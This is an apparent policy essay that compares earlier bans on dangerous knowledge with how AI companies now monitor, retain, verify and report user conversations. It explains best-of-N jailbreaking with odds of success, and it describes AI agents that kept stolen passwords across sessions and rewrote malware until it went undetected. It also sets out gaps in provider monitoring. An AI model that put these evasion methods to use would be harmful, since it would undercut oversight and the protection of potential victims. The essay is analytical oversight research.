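The European Union turned to restricting the ingredients of homemade explosives. The men who killed 52 people in London in 2005 had made their explosives from products on general sale, and in 2010 the European Commission proposed limits on selling such chemicals, known as explosives precursors. While legislators were debating the proposal, Anders Breivik killed eight people in Oslo with a fertiliser bomb. The EU adopted its first regulation in 2013. After the attackers in Paris and Brussels again used homemade explosives, it replaced that law with the stricter Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February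 2021.

The regulation bars the public from buying some chemicals above a set strength, such as hydrogen peroxide above 12 per cent, except under licence in countries that issue licences. For a longer list of chemicals, shops and online marketplaces have to report suspicious purchases and attempted purchases within 24 hours. The regulation lists the signs: a customer who seems not to know what the product is for, wants an odd quantity or combination, refuses to show identification, or insists on an unusual way of paying. When a business buys a restricted chemical, the seller has to check the buyer's identity and keep the record for 18 months.

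This is a narrow kind of surveillance. Shop staff watch the people who buy a few dozen substances, much as banks watch for suspicious payments, and report only unusual purchases to the police. It also depends on someone following up the reports. Norwegian customs gave Breivik's name to the security service months before his attack because he had made a small purchase from a Polish chemicals firm, but the service did not act on it in time.

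The United States faced the same problem and did much less. Timothy McVeigh's fertiliser bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. Congress did not order a registration scheme for sales of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser he used, until 2007. The Department of Homeland Security proposed rules in 2011 and had not finished them a decade later.

### Strong cryptography

Cryptography harms nobody directly, but it lets people hide, and US intelligence agencies wanted foreigners to use codes that the agencies could break. Until the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could usually export mass-market products only if the products used short, 40-bit keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of ordinary workstations.

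The controls failed in several ways at once. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then gave up. The rules covered software but not printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back in. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals who could offer better security. Courts added to the pressure. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of a gun bill that raises the same legal question, recounts that one federal appeals court found source code expressive in 1999, in an opinion it later withdrew, and that another held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects it. By then the Clinton administration had lifted most of the restrictions.

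Officials had tried to replace these controls. The Clipper chip, announced in 1993, would have encrypted telephone calls while the government held a copy of every key. Its use was voluntary, hardly anyone bought it, and the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to bypass the part that gave the government access. A 1994 law required telephone companies to build their networks so that the police could tap them, but it did not require them to decrypt messages whose keys only their customers held.

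After that, the agencies found ways around the encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency was spending about $250 million a year on a programme that included influencing the design of commercial products so that it could read their traffic. It also collected unencrypted telephone records, and messages from internet companies, which held them in readable form. Police forces broke into phones. In 2020, French and Dutch investigators read messages sent over EncroChat, a phone network popular with criminals. The FBI secretly ran a rival service, ANOM, and sold over 12,000 devices to people who believed their messages would be private.

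So governments stopped trying to control the tool and monitored its users in other ways. Some of this surveillance targeted suspects, and some covered a large share of the population. This case best fits the idea of a drift into surveillance, but I would not attribute most of that surveillance to the collapse of export controls, and the timing does not support doing so.

The largest surveillance programmes followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the agencies could have collected telephone records regardless of what happened to encryption. The attacks did not bring back the old controls on encryption either. Senator Judd Gregg called within days for guaranteed government access to encrypted messages, but dropped the idea within weeks.

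### Printable guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas group that promotes homemade guns, began posting gun files online in 2012, including those for a plastic pistol called the Liberator. According to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the State Department asked the group to take them down in May 2013. The department relied on the export rules that had once covered encryption, but it again acted too late, because people elsewhere already had copies.

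Some states have since restricted the files themselves. New Jersey forbids people to give them to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, and Defense Distributed sued. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) ruled against the group for a unanimous appeals court, reasoning that code mostly makes machines do things, so anyone seeking First Amendment protection for it must show that it also expresses ideas. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) says the ruling created a new five-factor test. The group has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and Edwards (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Court told New Jersey in September to answer. Knowledge bans on code are therefore easier to defend in US courts than they were in 2000, at least for now.

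They have not stopped people from making the guns. *'It's not going to work'* (Lieb, 2026) cites federal figures in which privately made guns recovered in crimes rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, though these include guns made without a printer. The gun control group Everytown counted a tenfold rise in recoveries of printed guns between 2020 and 2024, but from a low base, and commercial firearms still account for nearly all gun violence.

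In May 2026 New York became the first state to pass a law calling for "blocking technology" in 3D printers and computer-controlled milling machines. The technology would check every design before it is made and refuse those that would produce a gun or certain gun parts. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) gives a group of experts a year to recommend standards. It also lets the state build a library of the gun files it wants to keep from the public, so that software developers can test against them. If the experts decide that blocking is not feasible, the state need not issue regulations until they decide that it is. The requirement would start in 2029 at the earliest.

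California followed in September 2026 with a weaker law. An earlier version would have made it a crime to disable blocking software in order to make guns and, from December 2029, banned the sale of printers without it. Legislators dropped both provisions, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) show. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), nothing happens unless ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible. The state's justice department then has two years to issue rules, and the sales ban starts a year after that. If no standard exists by July 2029, the department can stop checking for one. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, expects ASTM never to publish one and calls the law "effectively neutered".

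Other states did not go this far. The Washington State Legislature's *HB 2321* would have required printers to have software that even a user with significant technical skill could not bypass. It died in committee in March 2026, while a companion bill aimed at people who intend to make guns became law. Colorado banned the printing of guns and gun parts in May. In *Governor Polis Signs HB 1144 Into Law*, Everytown urges the state to add blocking software and controls on files in its next session. As of December 2026, no state yet requires a printer to check what it prints.

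People disagree about whether the technology can work. A company that sells shape-recognition software told Lieb that the technology is ready. Bill Decker, who heads a printing trade association, supports both laws but expects them to fail because people will alter their designs or print elsewhere. Some harmless objects also look like gun parts, and a print file contains only a shape, which often does not reveal the object's purpose. Lieb's examples include pipes and an S-shaped wall hanger that resembles a part for converting a rifle to automatic fire.

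Blocking software would have to examine everybody's designs to find the few it is meant to block. Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, reports fears that governments or companies would later add protest symbols or copyrighted spare parts to the list of forbidden shapes. A printer could check designs without reporting anyone, by comparing each one with a stored list and refusing to print any that match. If the check runs on a company's servers instead, the company receives a copy of every design. Mir (2026), in *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder*, warns that the New York law will let manufacturers collect their customers' data.

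### Comparing the outcomes

Governments responded by controlling materials, making sellers watch their customers, trying to build monitoring into a general tool, or tolerating the spread of the information. Most cases involve more than one of these responses.

| Case | Scarce material? | Harm from one attack | Few firms between user and tool? | Attack first? | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
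| Nuclear weapon design | Yes | A city | Yes, for material and equipment | Wartime use only | Control of materials |
| Bomb-making instructions | Partly | Usually up to a few hundred deaths | No, but shops are easy to identify | Yes | EU: limits on materials and monitoring of sellers; US: mostly toleration |
| Strong cryptography | No | Indirect | Yes for phone networks, no for free software | No | Toleration of the tool, surveillance by other routes |
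| Printable guns | No | Usually a few deaths | Partly | Many separate crimes | Mostly toleration of the tool; monitoring of printers planned in two states |
| General AI | Depends on the weapon | Possibly far more than a city | Yes for closed models, no for downloaded ones | Not on a catastrophic scale | Open |

The best predictor of whether governments left ordinary people alone is whether there was a scarce material to control. Where there was one, governments relied on controlling it and mostly did not interfere with the public. The EU's experience suggests that the material need not be very scarce, because it was enough to control a chemical that shops sell but few households need at high strength. Legislators turned to 3D printers partly because they could not control plastic in the same way.

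Governments try harder to control things that can do more harm, but the size of the harm doesn't predict whether they watch the public. Nuclear weapons are by far the most destructive item in the table, yet controlling them has involved little monitoring of ordinary citizens. The plan to inspect everyone's designs concerns the weapon that kills the fewest people at a time. Under a simple version of the surveillance argument, we would expect the reverse. The likely reason is that nuclear weapons, the danger people feared most, happened to depend on something rare.

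A government can give orders to a company far more easily than to millions of users. Telephone companies had to make their networks tappable, but the volunteers who shared the encryption program PGP had no network. 3D printers are an intermediate case because a few manufacturers could install blocking software, but a skilled hobbyist can replace the software or build a printer from parts.

Attacks speed up government responses but don't determine what they are. The EU tightened its rules after bombings, but the United States did little about fertiliser after Oklahoma City and imposed no new limits on encryption after September 11. New York acted because of a steady rise in gun recoveries rather than a single disaster, although police think the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare was probably killed with a printed gun in 2024.

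These differences within a case are more informative than the differences between cases. The same recipes were available in Europe and America, and the same gun files in New York, Washington and Colorado, but the laws differ. The failure of a knowledge ban therefore does not by itself determine what comes next, which also depends on lobbying, constitutional rights and the habits of each legislature.

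### How far the precedents apply to AI

Four cases cannot support a general law, particularly when there are four possible explanations for the outcomes. All four are also conspicuous failures, so they exclude any ban that quietly held. Adding other cases would change the overall pattern. In 2006 the United States moved certain cold medicines behind the pharmacy counter and made buyers sign a logbook, to make methamphetamine harder to produce. This is another example of monitoring by sellers. Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes, which shows that a check inside a general tool can work for decades when the forbidden pattern is fixed and central banks design it to be recognisable. Nearly all of this evidence comes from democracies. Authoritarian governments monitor general tools such as the internet for political reasons, whether or not any knowledge ban has failed.

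AI has some features of each case. Governments can control some of the materials for a biological weapon, but a cyberattack requires no material comparable to plutonium. AI's nearest equivalent is the advanced chips that developers need to train the strongest models, but someone who downloads a finished model needs far fewer chips to run it.

AI differs most from printers in the companies that stand between the user and the tool. A printer manufacturer normally never sees what its customers make. A company that runs a closed model receives every request in readable form, often with an explanation of what the user is trying to do, and it can change its checks overnight without recalling a machine. That makes monitoring easy, and governments have usually started with whichever firms were easiest to instruct. Open-weight models are more like PGP, because no company stands between the user and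 the tool.

If governments behave as they did before, they will probably control whatever materials they can, press AI companies to monitor their customers, and mostly tolerate what people run on their own machines. That would fall well short of pervasive surveillance. But none of these cases involved a weapon that could devastate civilization and be made from common materials alone. Bostrom's argument is about such a weapon, which no government has yet faced.

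## How AI companies monitor what users do

AI companies began monitoring their customers largely on their own initiative. US law requires them to report apparent child abuse images, but they designed most of their other checks themselves. Each company sees only its own users' requests, and some of those go through a cloud company that hosts the model.

### From the request to the ban

The provider first sees an account, which a private user normally opens with an email address or phone number, plus a payment card for a paid plan. A business receives an *API key*, a kind of password that lets its software send requests to the model. The provider often cannot tell which of the business's employees or customers wrote a request, and sometimes an outsider is using the key without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August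 2026, describes a criminal who used a victim's stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Classifiers then check the request and the answer. No person is involved at this stage, and business customers cannot opt out. When Anthropic has agreed not to store a customer's prompts and outputs, it still keeps the classifiers' results, so it can build up a record of an account's suspicious requests without keeping the requests. A company can also fail to run its classifiers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic did not run its bioweapon classifiers on these chats for eleven months.

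When a classifier flags a request, the provider can block it or hand it to a weaker model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes how this works for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. Requests about hacking, biology or chemistry can go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says happens in under 5 per cent of sessions. A student with a harmless question about viruses still gets an answer, so rerouting a request by mistake does less harm than refusing it would, and the company can flag more requests. But even 1 per cent of sessions would be far more than the number of people planning an attack, so at this step the classifier is mostly detecting sensitive subjects.

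The provider usually stores the conversation. Chats in consumer apps generally stay in the user's history until the user deletes them, and the company generally keeps them for up to about a month after that. For businesses that connect through its API, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default. These logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results.

Stored conversations let software look for patterns that no single request reveals. One is *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. If a model's safeguards stop 99.5 per cent of such attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 500 variations has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The true chance would be lower because variations on one prompt are not really independent, but repetition still helps the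 attacker. A classifier that checks each request separately has to catch every one to stop the attack, whereas software that examines them together can detect the repetition.

Other attacks consist of steps that each look harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

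People review conversations late in the process, if at all. Under the rules for its strongest models, Anthropic's employees cannot normally read a business customer's stored conversations. If the software flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each time they do. The company can then warn the user or suspend or ban the account, and in rare cases it tells the police. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) reports that flagged material can stay on file for up to two years.

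### How much misuse the companies find

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans.

These totals are a poor guide to how many people attempt anything dangerous. Anthropic does not break them down by reason, and it can ban an account for any breach of its terms, including use from a country where it does not offer service. One person can also open thousands of accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called *distillation*. The eightfold increase could come from more users, more fake accounts or better detection.

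In its case reports, Anthropic sorts the misuse it disrupted into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. One case involved a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's AI agents monitored whether security software had detected its malware, and rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic disrupted the group's activity only after the group had taken more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

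Banning an account too late does not raise the catch rate, but it still protects later victims from a group that robs one after another. It would be useless against somebody who needs to release a pathogen only once, so success against hackers is weak evidence that the same monitoring would stop a biological attack.

Only one of the published cases, an instance of distillation, involved Fable 5 or the related model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says that the safeguards on these models greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The safeguards may explain why there was only one case, but the models were also available for only part of the period, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed. OpenAI publishes similar case studies, and by October 2025 it had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024.

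### The dispute over stored conversations

Before June 2026, a bank or law firm could often negotiate *zero data retention*, a contract term under which the provider does not keep the customer's prompts and outputs. Anthropic withdrew that option for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it released them on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards and Mythos 5 is available only to approved partners. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required every conversation with either of them to be stored for 30 days, whether the customer bought access from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

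Anthropic argued that larger patterns of misuse, such as espionage and extortion campaigns, can be seen only across many requests. The rule applies to covered models, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as those whose abilities substantially exceed earlier generations' and would create elevated risk if misused. By November the list had grown from two models to six, while older Claude models stayed under their previous terms. No other policy at a leading AI company ties increased monitoring so directly to more capable AI.

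The rule changed nothing for private users, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected only organisations that had negotiated an exemption, and many of them objected. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to Willing. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* recounts that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to test the model because that would have exposed its secret questions. In a risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals did not adopt it.

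On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a way to find patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff read the requests. The conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that the customer holds. Automated systems analyse the conversations. When they detect a risk, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity, and can restrict the customer on that basis. The customer sees the full alert and can share the conversation with OpenAI to appeal.

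Anthropic announced a similar scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. It says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Many of these companies already monitored their own employees and accepted the case for monitoring AI use. They objected to outsiders holding and reading the data, which could include privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, so the scheme allows customers to store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software searches a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and sends any flags to the customer's security team.

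Anthropic described this as "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)", as quoted in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. That description is too generous, because real zero retention leaves no copy to steal, subpoena or search. When the plan leaked, Popular AI (2026) had already objected in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that changing where a mandatory copy is kept doesn't remove the requirement to keep one.

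### What is in force now

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in late November 2026. Pogorelec reports that it works with Anthropic's platform and with Amazon's and Google's clouds, with support for Microsoft's still to come. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google, the cloud company runs the checks. The alerts, called Safety Cases, contain neither prompts nor responses, so the customer's staff have to look up the conversation in their own storage. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications.

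The rules for business customers now look like this:

| Arrangement | Who stores conversations | Can the AI company's staff read them? | Who receives alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: default for Fable and Mythos | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days | Approved reviewers can, normally after a flag | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | No, if the customer chooses fully automated review | The customer |
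| Anthropic: temporary zero retention for Fable | Normally nobody | Normally there is nothing to read | Anthropic, from checks on live requests |
| OpenAI: default | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | Yes, when investigating abuse | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | No, except images flagged as possible child abuse | The customer in full; OpenAI sees type and severity |
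| OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI, in encrypted form | Only if the law requires it, or for the same images | The customer in full; OpenAI sees type and severity |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | Yes | OpenAI |

The last two rows qualify OpenAI's promise to preserve zero retention. OpenAI reserves the right to make certain models ineligible for zero retention for specific customers, after notifying them in writing. It can also impose Safety Retention and have people read what the classifiers flag, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI can therefore do to a single customer what Anthropic did to all of its customers in June.

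A company can promise that no employee will read a conversation while its software still has access to it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes "our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it". Software has to read text to analyse it, wherever the text is stored. When that article appeared in August, neither company had disclosed its specific criteria for misuse or published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since issued a technical white paper. Without published criteria, customers cannot easily tell if a system built to find hackers and bioterrorists starts looking for something else.

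Litigants can also seek stored data through the courts. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data. Neither company has addressed whether someone suing it could obtain logs from a customer's own cloud account.

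Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, for instance of a dishonest employee or someone who stole its API key. But a customer that is planning an attack learns from the flag that it has been noticed. OpenAI partly avoids this problem because it also receives the type and severity of the alert. Anthropic did not specify in its announcement whether it receives a comparable signal, though it still runs its real-time classifiers on all traffic and can act on what they find. The risk of alerting an attacker matters little while the customers are large banks, but it would matter a lot if anyone who registered a small company could get the same terms.

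The 30-day window is better for detecting hacking than biological misuse. One breach in Anthropic's case reports took hours from first access to bulk theft, so a month of data covers many attacks from start to finish. In the months-long biology project that Amodei fears, software limited to the past 30 days of data could miss how early questions relate to later ones, unless it had already flagged and kept the early ones.

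### Who has to prove their identity

Analysis across accounts works much better if the provider knows which accounts belong to the same person, and a ban is more effective if that person cannot return under another name. Identity checks have become more common since 2025, but they still apply to few people.

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that use its API. To get access to some of its most advanced models, an organisation must have someone submit a government-issued ID, which can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Ordinary ChatGPT users are exempt from this rule, but OpenAI does check their age, for reasons unrelated to weapons. Since January 2026 it has estimated from users' behaviour and account details whether they are under 18, and an adult wrongly treated as a child can correct the mistake with a selfie or an ID.

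In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification through an outside company, Persona. Users may have to photograph a passport or driving licence and take a live selfie. Under its policy, Anthropic can ask when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of its safety and integrity checks. The policy is broad enough to cover a great many people, but the company said it was starting with a few uses, and most people can still open an account without showing a document. Anthropic's figures on banned accounts do not include how many users it has asked for identification.

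A shutdown in June showed how little Anthropic knew about its users. Three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company withdrew both models because a US export order restricted access by foreign nationals. Geoffrey Mattson, the head of the identity security firm SecureAuth, told Willing that a complete shutdown was the only way to comply, "because we don't actually know who's using a model". Mattson sells identity checks and has an interest in this conclusion, but the shutdown supports it, since a company that could reliably tell Americans from foreigners could have blocked only the foreigners.

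### Tying dangerous abilities to credentials

Checking a user's identity doesn't show whether they have a good reason to ask how a virus evades vaccines, so proposals for credential-based access also require evidence of that reason. A virologist might have to show that they work at a recognised laboratory and have approval for a particular project. The provider would then relax its safeguards for that person on that subject. Everybody else would get refusals or the weaker model.

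Anthropic and OpenAI already give some approved users access that other users don't have. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5 to the US government, approved biology researchers and partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending important software. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a Cyber Verification Program for organisations whose legitimate work would otherwise trigger its safeguards. OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

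Mattson expects rules like the know-your-customer rules for banks, which would require the provider of a very powerful model to certify that the customer's intentions are good. That standard would be demanding because intentions don't leave records, unlike the names, ownership and sources of money that banks check. A workable rule would probably have to require evidence of a legitimate job instead.

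A verified customer's AI agent can start other agents, which can start more, and Mattson says there is hardly any standard way to tell who is responsible for what they do. Each agent would need to pass on its credentials with limits attached, so that an agent authorised to test one company's network could not use the same permission on another's.

If only verified specialists can use a model's dangerous abilities, the provider has less reason to identify other users or keep their conversations. But it still needs a classifier to check whether each request falls in the restricted area. In biology, filtering the training data could remove much of the need for that classifier. The specialists would face more scrutiny than they do now, which may be reasonable for people who already handle pathogens under licence.

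### How close this comes to pervasive surveillance

On their own services, the leading companies already use software to check nearly every conversation with their strongest models, including those of customers with zero retention. They usually keep some copy for later analysis. If a telephone company used software to check every call for signs of crime, most people would consider it mass surveillance, regardless of what the company's staff were allowed to hear.

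Pervasive surveillance as defined here would also have to include other providers and privately owned machines, which these checks do not cover. Each company analyses its own traffic and generally cannot see what a user does elsewhere, so a plotter can divide the work between several services. Most users also remain unverified. Unlike the High-tech Panopticon, which would follow a person everywhere, provider monitoring is tied to an account, and a user can open a new one.

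The retention dispute partly supports the prediction that monitoring grows with capability. Anthropic extended monitoring before any catastrophe and without any law requiring it, and openly stated its reasons. Within three months, it had to compromise because customers complained and a competitor offered better terms. The compromise changed who holds the data and who may read it, but Anthropic kept the automated analysis across requests, which OpenAI now does too.

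Businesses won these concessions because they could take large contracts elsewhere. Private users had no such influence, and neither company offered them the new arrangements. Both companies still keep private users' conversations, though a lone attacker of the kind Amodei describes is more likely to use a personal account than one belonging to a bank.

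## Reports to police, false alarms and missed plots

An AI company that finds a dangerous user can close the account, but only the state can search a home or seize a weapon. The catch rate therefore depends partly on which cases companies pass to the police and on what the police do with them. Few such cases are public, and the best documented one involves a school shooting in Canada.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

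Canadian police said an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, before killing herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned her but did not refer her, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". Some employees urged the company's leaders to notify the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety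 changes from OpenAI*. Lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled advice to notify the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia is also suing the company in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it found her second account only after her name became public.

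The software had therefore worked, and the failure came when people had to decide how serious the case was. It is much less clear whether a report would have saved anyone. The law professor Robert Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, points out that the police already knew her well. Officers had answered several mental-health calls at her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. They had also seized guns from the household, but the lawful owner, another person, petitioned to get them back. A report from OpenAI might have added little to what the police knew, or it might have changed how they judged it.

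OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring users to police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess hard cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it found it today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. According to Diab, OpenAI later agreed to re-examine past cases under the new rules.

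### What Canadian lawmakers did next

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. Most of the public argument has been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16, but the bill also covers AI chatbots. Companies would have to publish their procedures for contacting the police about serious risks and say how often they use them, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The bill does not require them to report dangerous users to the police. A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when to make such reports, according to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers.

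The bill is stricter about the conversation itself. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, the service must interrupt at once and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) says this is almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. Companies that break the rules could face penalties of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and larger fines for the worst offences.

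The Epoch Times opinion piece *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that this amounts to a duty to monitor every chat, since a company must examine every conversation to find the ones that meet the threshold for interruption. That seems right, but a chatbot already has to process every message to answer it, so it could interrupt a user without storing the conversation or alerting anyone. The bill would therefore require automated checks but not reports to the state.

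A duty to report has practical drawbacks. The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) quotes Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, as saying that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". She also told the radio station CKOM that a legal minimum standard would probably not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. If so, such a law would not have led OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account.

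Diab opposes a duty to report because AI companies lack context. People ask chatbots for help with crime novels and violent games, or vent to them. Even clinicians who know a patient's history find it hard to predict violence. A company that risks punishment for staying silent will report ambiguous cases to protect itself, and the police will have to sort them. Some commentators would send the reports to an independent agency staffed by threat assessors, much as Canadian banks report to a financial intelligence centre. Diab thinks this would help with accountability, but the agency would still be working from fragments of text.

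Pressure for tougher measures grew in September, when media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. British Columbia's attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a separate bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

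MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that, as of December 5, a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. When the government introduced the bill, officials told Reuters that passing it could take a year and setting up the regulator another 18 months (Cheng). On that schedule, the regulator would not be working before the end of 2028.

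### An arrest in Florida

In late September 2026, sheriff's deputies in Lee County, Florida, arrested a woman over messages she had written to Claude. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the arrest report. On September 26 the woman allegedly wrote that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the statements, and human reviewers passed them to the police. Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. She said she used AI like a "diary".

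This account of Anthropic's part comes from investigators. The company had not commented publicly when the case became widely known in early October, and Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that it had not confirmed the case. The account is consistent with Anthropic's privacy policy, which lets the company give personal data to the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property.

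The arrest can't be counted as a success or a false alarm, because nobody outside the investigation knows whether the woman meant to attack anyone. The criminal charge doesn't show whether she did, because the law punishes the threat itself. An arrest also prevents anyone from finding out what the person would otherwise have done.

Both cases involve ordinary violence, and no knowledge ban had failed in either, because neither suspect needed an AI to learn that guns are deadly. Yet these cases have done more to bring AI companies into contact with the police than any bioweapon plot. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counts at least three such conversations that had reached the police since August. Ordinary threats are far more common than plots to cause mass destruction, so they are usually what prompts people to ask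 why a company didn't report a danger it could see. Each missed case is then a reason to lower the threshold for reporting. This fits Bostrom's account of a drift towards surveillance for everyday motives.

### What US law allows and requires

When de Mello Barreto wrote *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025) for the Institute for Law and AI, no general US law required AI companies to report dangerous users. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to their users' communications, with exceptions that include consent and the ordinary course of business. It also lets a provider alert the authorities if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

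The word "immediate" suits a shooting better than a pandemic. Someone six months away from producing a pathogen may pose a far greater danger than someone with a gun, but not an immediate one. If a company waits until the danger is imminent, the plotter may no longer need its model. The company can rely on its users' consent instead, and Anthropic's policy does not mention imminence. But de Mello Barreto notes that lawyers often question whether agreeing to a privacy policy counts as consent.

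Two existing laws show how a duty to report could work. The first requires a provider that finds child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but does not require the provider to look for it. That limit matters because the Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government but not by private companies, and courts might treat companies as agents of the government if a law ordered them to search. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court upheld the existing arrangement because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

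The drawback is that a company can avoid reporting by not looking. De Mello Barreto gives the example of Meta, which reports abuse images from public Facebook feeds but cannot see what people send each other on WhatsApp, where messages are encrypted by default. A reporting duty for AI could similarly reward companies for designing services that prevent the company from reading what users write. Companies that do look can file many reports, as OpenAI did when it sent the center about 75,000 in the first half of 2025, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier.

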